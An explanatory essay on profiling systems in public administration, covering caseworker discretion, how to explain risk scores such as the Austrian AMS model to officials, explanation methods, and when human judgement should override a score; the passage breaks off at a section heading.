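# Explaining profiling systems to the officials who use them: general explanations and human discretion in public administration

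## What is a profiling system, and what is left for the official to decide?

A profiling system is a model that uses personal data to score or group people by a predicted trait or outcome. Public agencies use such systems to ration staff time, for example when choosing which jobseekers to help intensively, which tax returns to have a person read, and which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The model gives each person or case a risk score, which is a number or category, and an official then acts on the case. The official usually keeps formal authority over the decision. An agency that wants officials to use their own judgment rather than just approve what the score suggests can tell them beforehand how the model generally behaves. Whether that helps depends on what the score predicts, what officials may do with it, and what kind of explanation they get.

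### Three uses

Public employment services use profiling to predict whether someone who registers today will become long-term unemployed, which typically means still being out of work after a year. The counsellor sees a probability or a risk category and decides how much support to offer and what kind. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) splits the work of such "action-takers" into two decisions: whether to accept or override the model's prediction for a person, and which intervention to choose. The score usually gives little guidance on the choice of intervention. In one of the paper's examples, pupils at risk of not graduating may be struggling with a single course, with bullying or with transport, and each problem calls for different help. Jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment may likewise need different kinds of help.

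Tax offices and benefit agencies instead predict whether a return or claim is wrong, through error or fraud. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) draws on Dutch fieldwork from 2015 and 2016 and shows how small the official's share of the decisions can be. Software settled about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. Fraud risk rules picked out the rest, which a tax official handled by hand. In child benefit, software decided 77% of applications in 2014. Civil servants handled those with a fraud tag and those with an international element for which the databases held too little information. A third Dutch arrangement, System Risk Indication, linked files from several agencies. The social affairs ministry passed reports of heightened risk to the agency that had requested the analysis, which could then open an enquiry. In all three arrangements, officials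 can disagree with a flag, but they have no chance to question the absence of one because they never receive the unflagged cases.

Child welfare agencies usually use profiling systems at referral, when somebody reports a concern about a child. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give it as an example of a model whose workings experts can still understand. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from historical child welfare records. The screener has the score and the content of the referral, and must judge whether the referral warrants an investigation. Mistakes are serious because an unnecessary investigation burdens a family and a missed one may leave a child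 in danger.

These systems use different kinds of models. Rystrøm and colleagues distinguish hand-coded systems, in which people write the rules, from systems that learn their rules from data, and they divide the latter by whether an expert can inspect what the model has learned. The Dutch fraud risk rules were hand-coded, although the tax administration had announced that data analysis would replace them. The kind of model affects what anyone can explain, but even hand-written rules can be too complex for a person to follow when thousands of them interlock.

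### What discretion means

Discretion is an official's freedom, in law and in practice, to choose among permitted actions in a case. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, notes that researchers often quote Kenneth Culp Davis's 1969 definition, under which an officer has discretion wherever the effective limits on the officer's power leave a free choice, including the choice to do nothing. The word "effective" matters because a rule that nobody enforces doesn't limit an official's choices. Officials may also have little discretion in practice if they don't have time to use it.

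The modern study of officials' discretion starts with Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky looked at police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens and hand out benefits or sanctions. He argued that these workers in effect make public policy, because their decisions determine what citizens receive from the state. Detailed rules govern much of the work but do not remove this power, because workers must also respond to individuals, and they keep meeting people whose circumstances the drafters did not foresee. Lipsky thought some discretion in welfare programmes could not be eliminated.

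The discretion officials have in law can differ from the discretion they have in practice. Tony Evans, whose work Hupe reviews, distinguishes de jure discretion, an officially recognised authority to decide, from de facto discretion, the power to act that exists because nobody effectively controls the worker. Hupe makes a related distinction between the discretion a rule maker grants, which may help to explain officials' behaviour, and the discretion officials use, which is itself behaviour to be explained. A regulation that permits overrides of a profiling system (decisions to depart from what the score suggests) is therefore no evidence that officials make any.

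Lipsky's readers mostly worried that officials had more freedom in practice than the law gave them. With profiling systems, the worry is usually that officials have full legal authority but can make little use of it in practice. This problem is older than machine learning, and the best-known account of it concerns Dutch student grants.

### From the caseworker to the system designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows the Dutch student grants office through several decades of computerisation. Early on, its officials had enormous leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Some officials knew their students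 personally and telephoned to ask how they were getting on.

Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step required the office to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less room for judgement with each addition. By the early 1980s the official still formally assessed the application, but could do little except accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of agency a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, the remaining staff became form processors, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. Once applicants began to enter their own data, from the later 1990s, the form processors started to disappear too. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles routine cases.

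Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. Someone still had to decide what a vague term in the statute meant, which data counted and how one process fed the next, but these people now made those choices once, for everybody. For example, the designers built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into the student finance system, and the administrative court later rejected that reading. Bovens and Zouridis see some gain in the change, because an official might look out of the window to see who came by car and software does not. But they also ask who holds the designers accountable.

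The evidence comes from two Dutch cases, student grants and traffic fines, so the authors limit their claim to large agencies that take thousands of similar decisions under laws with an if/then structure. They expect automation to be harder where a law only lists interests for the official to weigh, and they leave open whether anything similar happens in teaching, nursing or policing. The claim therefore fits tax assessment well, but employment counselling and child welfare screening less well.

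Later research on this claim is mixed. Zouridis and colleagues stand by it and add that a new group, the data analysts who search for patterns in an agency's records, also has wide discretion. But they also report work by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that operational staff in automated agencies kept room for interpretation. In that account, discretion is hidden rather than moved, because instructions and management reports replace personal contact between the front line and the rest of the organisation, and others no longer see the judgements that staff make. Officials can also shape the outcome through the data they enter. A comparison of employment services in Australia and Denmark gives some support to the original claim, since professionals there felt more like screen-level bureaucrats after automated classification was introduced.

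These findings are compatible if we distinguish choosing which cases to assess from deciding each case. When Zouridis and colleagues wrote, human officials with discretionary powers still made many of the Dutch tax assessments of small and medium-sized businesses, but an algorithm had taken over the choice of which cases reached them. The officials still had discretion within each case, though perhaps out of view.

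Another reason to apply the older claim to profiling with care is that a profiling system predicts a fact that nobody yet knows, and the law does not dictate what follows from the prediction. A grants system computes an entitlement that the law has already fixed, at least in principle. Designers and managers of profiling systems instead choose which outcome to predict, which data to use and how many people to flag. The number flagged often depends on staffing. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a mental health outreach team that could take on 200 people at a time and a housing team that could inspect about 300 buildings a month. When a model learns its weights from data, nobody deliberately chooses some of what determines a score. It seems more accurate to say that part of the caseworker's discretion has moved to designers and part has been replaced by patterns in historical data.

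### Two distinctions between explanations

An official who did not design the system and sees only its output needs some explanation of it. Explanations differ in what they cover and when they are given, and discussions of them often conflate these two differences.

A general explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a case explanation gives the reasons for one person's score. The technical literature calls these global and local explanations. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, in a typical policy problem a global explanation summarises the patterns that generally go with high risk scores, and a local one identifies the factors that affected one individual's score. A good general explanation should let readers predict, reasonably often, how the model will treat a case they have not yet seen.

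Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish explanations of a system's functionality from explanations of specific decisions, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. In credit scoring, for example, a company can tell an applicant before any decision what types of data the system considers, what the score is for and how it may affect her interest rate. After the decision, it can also tell her which of her own data counted and with what weight. They argue that an explanation given beforehand can logically cover only functionality, because the reasons for a decision do not exist until the decision does. They make an exception for a simple model that the company has fully disclosed, because the applicant could in principle work out her own result in advance.

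"Before" here means before the automated decision, and the explanation goes to the person the decision affects. When an official uses the score to decide the outcome, the system produces the score first and the official decides later. A case explanation normally cannot come before the score, but it can easily come before the official's decision. The table below separates explanations given before the official's decision from those given after it.

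| | Before the official decides | After the official has decided |
|---|---|---|
| **General explanation** | Caseworkers attend a briefing on what data the model uses, what tends to raise a score and how often its flags are right. *This is the central combination.* | A reviewer who handles an objection reads an account of how the model selected claims that year. |
| **Case explanation** | The caseworker sees a list of the facts that raised this claimant's score while the file is still open. | The agency writes to the claimant with the facts that led it to check her claim. |

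The briefing in the upper left is the only one of the four that an agency can give once and officials can use in every later case. Some specialists would also expect the least from it. Amarasinghe and colleagues rate global explanations derived from opaque models after training as not applicable to a caseworker's decisions about whether to intervene and how. They look to local explanations instead, because the caseworker has to spot unreliable individual predictions and choose a response that suits the person.

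That rating is a judgement based on experience with policy projects and a reading of the methods literature, not on a trial with officials. The same authors find no adequate validation of local explanations for these decisions either. They also accept that a list of factors may be too little, and that an official may need to know how the model behaves for similar people and how the person at hand compares with those in the training data, both of which require knowledge of the model beyond the single score. Their notion of a global explanation covers the patterns behind high scores, but a briefing could include more, such as how often a high score turns out to be right, which is probably the first thing a caseworker should know about a flag.

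### One invented benefit agency

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims in a year, of which 5,000 are wrong, and has enough staff to check 4,000. A profiling system scores every claim, and the agency flags the 4,000 with the highest scores for a case audit, an official check of the claim. Of the flagged claims, 1,000 are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
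| Flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 92,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the flagged cases that an official receives that really have the predicted problem. Here it is 1,000 divided by 4,000, or 25%. Recall is the share of all wrong claims, the problem the agency set out to reduce, that the system catches. Here it is 1,000 divided by 5,000, or 20%.

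The system's 25% success rate is good compared with checking claims at random. One claim in twenty is wrong, so 4,000 random checks would find about 200 wrong claims, and the system finds five times as many. But a flag is much less reliable as a judgment about any one claimant, because three out of four flagged claims are correct. Amarasinghe and colleagues give a similar example with lead hazards in homes. If 5% of households have a hazard, a model that selects homes of which 30% have one greatly improves on random inspection but is still wrong about 70% of its selections. An official who treats a flag as proof that a claim is wrong, rather than as a reason to check it, will usually be mistaken about the claimant.

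Overall accuracy would be a poor measure to include in the briefing. The system classifies 93,000 of the 100,000 claims correctly, or 93%, by flagging 1,000 wrong claims and leaving 92,000 correct ones alone. A system that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate but would find none of the wrong claims. This is why Amarasinghe and colleagues recommend judging such models by their precision among the cases an agency has the capacity to handle.

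Capacity also limits the share of wrong claims that can be caught. With 4,000 checks, even a perfect model could find only 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong claims, or 80%. The actual system misses 4,000 of the 5,000. However well officials understand the scores, they cannot correct those misses by reviewing flagged files, because the missed claims are all among the 96,000 that officials are never sent.

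## What does a general explanation contain, and how is it made?

A briefing on a profiling system describes how a person's data turn into a score. Anyone can read this off a simple model, but for a complex one somebody has to estimate it. The briefing also gives facts about the model as a whole, such as what it predicts, which years its data come from and how often it is wrong. The Austrian public employment service, AMS, is a good example of both kinds of content, because the slides it prepared for its staff and part of its model are public.

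### Coefficients, with an example from Austria

AMS had a research firm build a model of jobseekers' chances of finding work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes its two predictions. The short-term chance is the probability that a person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. The long-term chance is the probability of at least 180 days in the next two years. Clients with a short-term chance above 66% go into a high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% go into a low group, and everyone else goes into a middle group. According to the staff slides, *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), AMS wanted to save money on the high group, concentrate its resources on the middle group, and offer the low group separate counselling from July 2020. The Austrian data protection authority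 prohibited the system that year.

The short-term model for people who have just registered is a logistic regression:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if a feature applies to the person and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the coefficient, or weight, for that feature. The sum z is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and the second formula turns it into a probability p. For someone in the comparison group on every feature, z is just the constant, 0.10, which gives a probability of 52%.

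The table lists all the coefficients that Holl and colleagues give for this model, with the comparison group in brackets. The last column applies them to an invented jobseeker, a 35-year-old Austrian woman who completed an apprenticeship, works in a service job and has a young child. She lives in a district with the most favourable type of labour market. She has worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years and registered with AMS once in that time, for less than six months.

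| Feature (comparison group) | Coefficients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sex (man) | woman −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Age (under 30) | 30–49 −0.13; 50 or over −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Citizenship (Austria) | other EU +0.16; non-EU −0.05 | 0 |
| Education (compulsory school at most) | apprenticeship or vocational school +0.28; higher school certificate or degree +0.01 | +0.28 |
| Care duties (none) | yes −0.15 | −0.15 |
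| District labour market (type 1) | type 2 −0.34; type 3 −0.18; type 4 −0.83; type 5 −0.82 | 0 |
| Health impairment (none) | yes −0.67 | 0 |
| Occupation (services) | production +0.17 | 0 |
| Share of past four years in work (75% or more) | less than 75% −0.74 | 0 |
| Number of past four years with a registered spell (none) | one +0.65; two +1.19; three or four +1.98 | +0.65 |
| Longest registered spell (under 180 days) | 180 days or more −0.80 | 0 |
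| Most intensive AMS programme attended (none) | support −0.57; training −0.21; subsidised job −0.43 | 0 |
| Sum (z) | | 0.61 |

Her chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.61)), or 65%. This puts her in the middle group, assuming her long-term chance isn't below 25%. If she had no care duties, z would be 0.76 and her chance 68%, which would move her into the high group. The lower score may be better for her, since AMS planned to spend more on the middle group.

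Other single changes to her record have very different effects:

| Change | z | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 65% |
| A man with the same record and a child | 0.90 | 71% |
| Aged 50 or over | 0.04 | 51% |
| Attended an AMS training course | 0.40 | 60% |
| Never registered with AMS before | −0.04 | 49% |

The coefficient for sex accounts for only part of the man's higher chance. The rest comes from care duties, which the model counts only for women. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* calls this difference in treatment highly controversial.

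Coefficients show an official which features matter, in which direction and by how much. They take some practice to read, because the same coefficient moves a chance by more percentage points near 50% than near 0% or 100%. For example, being a woman lowers the chance from 52% to 49% for someone otherwise in the comparison group, and from 89% to 87% for someone who also has registered spells in three or four of the past four years.

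### What the coefficients hide

The last row of the second table is surprising because it gives some people who have been unemployed before better prospects than people who never have. The coefficients describe which people found work, not what helped them find it. Many of those who register every year and still work most of the time are probably seasonal workers, who go back to a job when the season starts. Registering more often would not improve anyone's prospects. The negative coefficient for training courses can also mislead, since AMS may send people on courses when they are already having difficulty. Marte-Huainigg correctly tells staff that the model rests on correlations, not causes, but they would probably remember an example like the seasonal workers for longer.

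Correlated features cause a second difficulty. Each coefficient describes the difference between people who are alike on every other feature, but real groups differ on several features at once. With other features held equal, being a woman lowers the score by about three percentage points. According to Holl and colleagues, however, 39% of men and 21% of women with complete records scored above 66% on registration, so women must also differ from men on other features that affect the score. A counsellor who hears only the coefficient for sex might conclude that the model treats men and women nearly alike, so a briefing that gives it should also give these two percentages.

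The equation also has no interactions, so each feature adds the same amount regardless of the person's other features. AMS partly got round this by using separate models. Marte-Huainigg counts 96, one for each combination of two predictions, four groups of clients and twelve points in a person's unemployment. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reports that AMS released only two of them. The models can differ in important ways. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) lists the coefficients of the model for young adults, in which being a woman raises the score. A counsellor who had learned from the equation above that being a woman lowers the score would be wrong about its effect for every client under 25.

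AMS looks up each client's score in a table with 81,000 rows, one for each possible combination of features, rather than calculating it with the equation. Holl and colleagues note that the outcomes observed for a combination can be used to improve the prediction. Achterhold and colleagues report that the published regression only represents the procedure AMS actually used, which sorts people into groups with the same features. By Marte-Huainigg's count, AMS had data on about 30,500 of the combinations, and more than ten cases for only about 7,700. The worked example therefore shows the result of the published equation, and the AMS table might contain a somewhat different score for the same woman. Neither Holl and colleagues nor Marte-Huainigg gives a figure for how closely the equation matches the scores, so its accuracy as an explanation is unknown.

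### Curves instead of single numbers

A logistic regression with one coefficient for age assumes that each extra year has the same effect on the log-odds. AMS avoids this by cutting age into three bands, but then a person's score jumps on their fiftieth birthday. A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The model still adds up separate contributions, so one graph per feature describes it completely. An explainable boosting machine is a recent version that also allows some terms for pairs of features, which can be drawn as coloured grids.

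Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, fitted such a model to Swiss records to predict long-term unemployment. Predicted risk rises with insured income (essentially previous pay) up to about 4,000 francs, falls between 4,000 and 6,000, and rises again above that. A single coefficient would have hidden this pattern. The raw curve for income also had sudden drops and spikes, which a domain expert judged to be artefacts. Räz smoothed the curves, which slightly reduced predictive performance. So a model that people can inspect may still need work before an official can understand it and an agency can justify to a client why a few francs of income changed her score.

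It is as easy to read causation into a curve as into a coefficient. Räz gives a fictitious example in which a caseworker might advise jobseekers with incomes above 6,000 francs to expect less pay, since this may lower their risk. He adds that insured income must be closely related to income expectations for this to apply. Even then, the curve compares different people with different past incomes, so it gives no evidence about what would happen if one of them accepted a lower wage.

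### Explaining a model that nobody can read

Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees. Räz's versions used 500 trees each, too many for anyone to follow. Four common methods describe such a model by changing its inputs and observing its outputs.

**Permutation importance** measures how much the model relies on a feature. An analyst shuffles that feature's values among people, so that each person gets somebody else's, and checks how much worse the predictions become:

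importance of feature j = AUC with the real data − AUC with feature j shuffled

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *From rules to forests*, Junquera and Kern (2025) used this method for models of long-term unemployment in Catalonia, with ten rounds of shuffling on a sample of 10,000 observations.

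The resulting ranking can show an official which entries in a file most need checking, but not whether a feature raises or lowers the score. It can also understate the importance of features that overlap. If a model uses both days worked and days unemployed, shuffling one may barely reduce the model's performance because the other carries nearly the same information, so both may look unimportant. Shuffling can also create impossible combinations of values, and the ranking then partly reflects how the model treats people who cannot exist. In the Austrian data, for example, it would produce clients with no earlier registered spell whose longest earlier spell lasted over 180 days.

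**Partial dependence** shows the direction of an effect. The analyst gives everybody the same value v for one feature, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values produces a curve:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, the other features of person i)

Here f is the model and n is the number of people. The curve for age, for example, would show the average score if everyone were 30, then if everyone were 31, and so on. Most officials could read this graph. But averages can hide opposite effects. If one model covered all Austrian jobseekers, and being a woman raised the score for young people but lowered it for older ones, the average effect of sex could be close to zero even though sex affected nearly everyone's score. The method also includes people who could not exist, because it would change every 20-year-old's age to 60 without changing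 her work history.

**Averaged SHAP values** start from case explanations. SHAP splits the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction among the features. It adds the person's feature values one at a time, records how the prediction changes when feature j comes in, and averages that change over every possible order:

φⱼ(x) = average over all orders of [v(features before j, plus j) − v(features before j)]

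In this formula v is the model's average prediction when the listed features have this person's values and the rest have values drawn from other people. To get a general explanation, the analyst removes the signs and averages over everyone:

importance of feature j = (1/n) × Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

Without the signs, the average doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. It also favours features that affect many people over those that affect a few people strongly. In the Austrian equation, the coefficient for a health impairment, −0.67, is nearly five times the coefficient for sex. If 2% of jobseekers had an impairment, 39% were women and the features were independent, the averaged SHAP value on the log-odds scale would be 0.03 for the impairment and 0.07 for sex. An official would conclude from the chart that health hardly matters, when for a client with an impairment it may matter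 more than anything else. Correlated features are a problem here too, because the result depends on how the analyst fills in the values still missing at each step.

**A surrogate tree** is a small decision tree that an analyst trains to copy the complex model's outputs rather than to predict the real outcome. Junquera and Kern built a shallow one to mimic their random forest. It gives officials a few rules of the form "if the last job ended over a year ago and the person is over 45, the score is usually high", and can show some interactions. Its quality depends on fidelity, the extent to which it agrees with the model:

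fidelity = number of cases where tree and model give the same result / number of all cases

For numerical scores, analysts often measure fidelity as the share of the variation in the model's scores that the tree reproduces. Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a tree can perfectly reproduce the scores of an inaccurate model.

A high fidelity figure can be uninformative when a model flags few cases. The invented benefit agency's model flagged 4,000 of 100,000 claims, so a tree that never flagged anything would agree with it 96% of the time. A tree that reproduced 3,000 of the flags and added 1,000 of its own would disagree with the model on 2,000 claims, so its fidelity would be 98%. But it would fail to explain a quarter of the flagged claims that officials receive. Agencies should therefore report fidelity among flagged cases as well as overall.

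### What the explanation methods leave out

An official cannot learn from any of these methods what outcome the score predicts. The Swiss model counts people as long-term unemployed if they received benefits in each of their first twelve months, so someone who missed a month's benefit without finding work would not count. The Catalan models predict a spell of unemployment of at least 365 days, and the Austrian one predicts a certain amount of work. Marte-Huainigg warns counsellors that the Austrian model estimates the chance of starting work, not whether a client is fit for placement. Achterhold and colleagues point out that many people in the training data had received help from AMS, so the score does not estimate what will happen if AMS does nothing. A counsellor who doesn't know this might treat a high chance as proof that the client needs no help, when similar people found work partly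 because they got some.

The training period matters because labour markets change. The 2018 Austrian documentation uses cases from 2015 and 2016. In Catalonia, Junquera and Kern trained their models on unemployment spells that began between 2017 and 2020 and tested them on spells from 2022. The share of spells that became long-term was 22% for 2017, 33% for 2020 and 17% for 2022. A model that reflected the 2020 figure would overstate most people's risk two years later. AMS added a correction for the business cycle to its 2020 model. Marte-Huainigg's slides from March 2020 have the word "Corona" and a question mark next to the unemployment forecast.

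Officials should also know which information the model lacks. The Austrian equation divides occupations into production and services, and includes nothing about language skills, housing or a client's own expectations. Junquera and Kern note that jobseekers' expectations were a remarkable predictor of long-term unemployment in two earlier studies. Marte-Huainigg says that about 30% of AMS clients have no complete data for the previous four years, and counsellors see no explanatory text for these clients.

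Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people with a score of 30% have the predicted outcome. A model can rank everyone in the right order and still give them all probabilities that are too high. Junquera and Kern argue that researchers neglect calibration, and give the example of a jobseeker who is told that she has a 95% risk of long-term unemployment where she lives. She might move to another region, but if the true figure were 55%, she might stay and avoid the cost of moving. They summarise calibration with the ratio of observed to expected cases, and with an index that averages the gap between predicted and actual frequencies across all scores. A table showing the actual outcomes in each score band would probably be more useful to officials.

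Holl and colleagues provide two rows of such a table. Of new cases in the high group, 80% reached the short-term target, and of those in the low group, 85% failed to reach the long-term target. The middle group, with about 64% of these cases, has no published figure. The two figures may also somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because they cover only combinations of features with at least ten cases and seem to come from the same cases that the firm used to estimate the model. Marte-Huainigg reduces all this to the statement that the predictions are usually right 80% of the time.

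Error rates can differ between groups of people even when an overall figure looks good. In AMS's documentation, the high group's success rate was 80% for both men and women. Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the model for young adults from its published coefficients and tested it on jobseekers under 25 in Vienna. Of those it placed in the high group, 50% found enough work, compared with 73% in the documentation. Among people who did not find enough work, the model wrongly placed 7% in the high group. This rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, so almost all of these mistakes must have concerned women, who could have lost support as a result.

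The test set had only about 200 people, of whom about 20 scored above 66%, although the results on all 678 people were similar. The data come from 2014, and some features are approximations. The paper also describes its coefficients as base-10 logarithms of the published odds ratios, but the logistic formula needs natural logarithms. If the scores were calculated that way, they would be too close to 50%, and too few people would have passed the 66% line. The result is a good reason to check error rates locally, but it is not a reliable estimate of them.

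### One page for a counsellor

AMS wrote plain answers to questions that clients might ask, such as what "employment history" includes. Its slides for staff list the features and explain the groups, but give no weights. The example page below shows what a counsellor could receive for the short-term model. The figures and coefficients behind it come from Holl and colleagues, and the rules on changing a client's group come from Marte-Huainigg.

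> **What the short-term job chance means and how far to trust it**
>
> This percentage estimates how likely a newly registered client is to have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. It is based on people with similar records in 2015 and 2016, many of whom had help from us. It does not measure your client's ability or effort, or show which kind of help would work. Clients above 66% go into the high group. Clients with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days in the next two years go into the low group. Everyone else goes into the middle group, unless a fixed rule applies, for example because the client has a job offer or is under 25. Recent work history matters most. The short-term chance is lower for people who worked less than three-quarters of the past four years or were registered with us for six months or more at a stretch. It is higher for people with several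 short spells, probably because many of them have seasonal jobs. Being 50 or over, having a health impairment and living in a weak labour market all lower it considerably, while an apprenticeship raises it. Being a woman lowers it slightly. Care duties lower it slightly more, but the model only counts them for women. Past courses also lower it, but this does not mean that courses do harm, as we may have sent people who were already struggling. About 20 in 100 clients in the high group did not find enough work, and about 15 in 100 in the low group did. We have no figure for the middle group. About 39 in 100 men and 21 in 100 women were in the high group. The model has no information on language skills, housing, childcare arrangements or what your client expects to happen, and it treats all service jobs alike. Two clients with the same entries get the same percentage, even if they differ in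 other ways. You should check the entries first, because a mistake in the file can change the result. If you know something that points to a different group, you should change the group and write down why, but you cannot do this where a fixed rule sets the group.

The page leaves out the formula and most of the coefficients, since counsellors do not need to recalculate scores. It would need a second version for young adults, because the sentence about women would be false for them. It would need a third for clients who have been registered for a year, because 45% of those with complete records were in the low group at that point, compared with 4% at registration. An agency with 96 models cannot expect counsellors to read 96 pages, so it has to choose between fewer models and a vaguer explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether counsellors make better decisions after reading a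 page like this.

### Is a complex model worth an approximate explanation?

An agency that uses a model people can read does not need a surrogate or other approximation to explain it. It would still have a reason to use a complex model if that model predicted much better. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of complex models are misleading because they don't faithfully reflect the model, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Räz accepts her point about explanations but finds a small trade-off.

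He compared five models on Swiss administrative records covering roughly 165,000 to 180,000 people a year, with 57 features per person. About 20% of them became long-term unemployed. He trained each model on one year and tested it on the next, and kept the 2019 data for a final test. The table averages his results for the earlier years.

| Model | Readable directly? | Mean AUC, 2015–2018 | AUC, 2019 |
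|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.749 | 0.7589 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.765 | 0.7593 |
| Random forest | No | 0.753 | 0.7435 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 0.769 | 0.7504 |
| Extreme gradient boosting | No | 0.772 | 0.7619 |

AUC measures how often a model ranks a person who became long-term unemployed as higher risk than a person who did not. Out of 1,000 such pairs in 2019, the best complex model ranked about 762 correctly and both readable models ranked 759 correctly. In the earlier years its lead was larger, at about 24 pairs over logistic regression and 7 or 8 over the explainable boosting machine. Räz doesn't know why logistic regression caught up in 2019, so it would be unwise to rely on its 2019 result. In every year, the explainable boosting machine came close to the best complex model and beat the random forest, which several employment services use.

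Räz did not tune the random forest or ordinary gradient boosting for this comparison but took their settings from earlier work on the same data. He also warns that some records may contain information from after the prediction date, which would make all five models look better than they are, though he expects their ranking to stay about the same. Some of the models called "readable" are still hard to read. His logistic regression, for example, used 115 of 120 possible inputs, too many for any briefing. Smaller models performed better than one might expect, and an explainable boosting machine with only five main features still had an AUC of just under 0.74.

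The Catalan evidence is a little more favourable to complex models. Junquera and Kern compared two kinds of logistic regression with a random forest and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting ranked jobseekers best and the random forest came second, but they call the improvement over logistic regression modest. The results they cite from other countries mostly have AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8, the same range as the Swiss ones. Their machine learning models did much better than the rules the Catalan employment service currently uses, whose weights come from human intuition. This is good evidence for replacing hand-set weights with estimated ones, but weaker evidence for using a random forest in particular. They did not test a generalised additive model, the readable alternative that did best in Switzerland.

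Junquera and Kern argue that models with similar AUCs aren't interchangeable, because two such models can disagree about individuals, and the choice between them then decides who gets help. But this applies to any choice of model, including one between two random forests, so it gives an agency no reason to prefer a model that its officials can't read. The best argument for complexity is that the straight-line assumptions of logistic regression are often hard to justify, as the Swiss income curve shows. A generalised additive model removes much of that problem without being opaque.

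For predicting long-term unemployment from administrative records, the extra accuracy of a complex model seems too small to justify an explanation that is only approximately true. An agency could reasonably decide otherwise if the gap in its own data were nearer to 24 pairs in 1,000 than to three and it had no readable model that did better than logistic regression. AUC alone cannot settle the choice, because it covers the whole ranking and an agency acts only on the cases it has staff to handle. Much depends on the cutoff. In Räz's figures, an explainable boosting machine with 30 main features had to flag about 49% of all jobseekers to catch 80% of those who would become long-term unemployed, and only about a third of the people flagged would have become long-term unemployed. Neither study covers benefit fraud or child welfare, where the predicted problem may be much rarer and the gap between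 models could be quite different.

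## When does an official's judgement add anything to a risk score?

A counsellor who has read a page like the Austrian example knows roughly how the model treats people and how often it is wrong. That knowledge can improve her decisions only if she has something to add to the score. If everything she knows about a client is already in the data, and the model weighs those data reasonably well, her changes will mostly introduce mistakes.

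An official's judgement can improve on a risk score under three conditions. She must know something relevant that is missing from the model. She must be able to tell when that knowledge should change the decision. And she must have the authority, time and incentive to act on it. An explanation of the model mainly helps her tell when her knowledge matters. It cannot give her facts about the person she is assessing, and it does not reduce her caseload or make her manager more tolerant of mistakes.

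### An innocent change of address

The invented benefit agency flagged 4,000 of its 100,000 claims, and 1,000 of the flagged claims were wrong. Suppose the model flagged 800 of the 4,000 because the claimant had recently changed address. In past data, people who had just moved made more errors, perhaps because some had moved in with a partner and not reported it. The model has only the date of the change. An official who opens the files can see that the change was innocent in all 800 cases, for example because the claimant went into sheltered housing or the council renumbered the street, although 40 of these claims are wrong for some other reason.

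| | Check every flagged claim | Dismiss the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| Wrong claims found | 1,000 | 960 |
| Correct claims checked | 3,000 | 2,240 |
| Precision | 25% | 30% |
| Recall | 20% | 19.2% |

By dismissing the 800, officials avoid 760 needless checks and miss 40 errors. That is an error rate of 5%, the same as among all claims the agency receives. So once an official knows why these people moved, the flag gives her no reason to treat them differently from anyone else.

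Whether she should dismiss them also depends on how bad a missed error is. The agency would have to check 20 of these claims to find one that is wrong, compared with three to four of the other flagged claims. Dismissal makes sense if finding an error is worth less than the effort of 20 checks, which seems plausible for a small overpayment. A child welfare screener with the same numbers might well investigate all 800 families. So an official's private knowledge can be correct without being a good enough reason to override the score.

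The agency gains more if it uses the freed time, but it would have to send officials other claims to check. If the 800 claims just below the original cutoff had an error rate of 15%, checking them would find 120 wrong claims, bringing the total to 1,080.

### Why the official must know what the model uses

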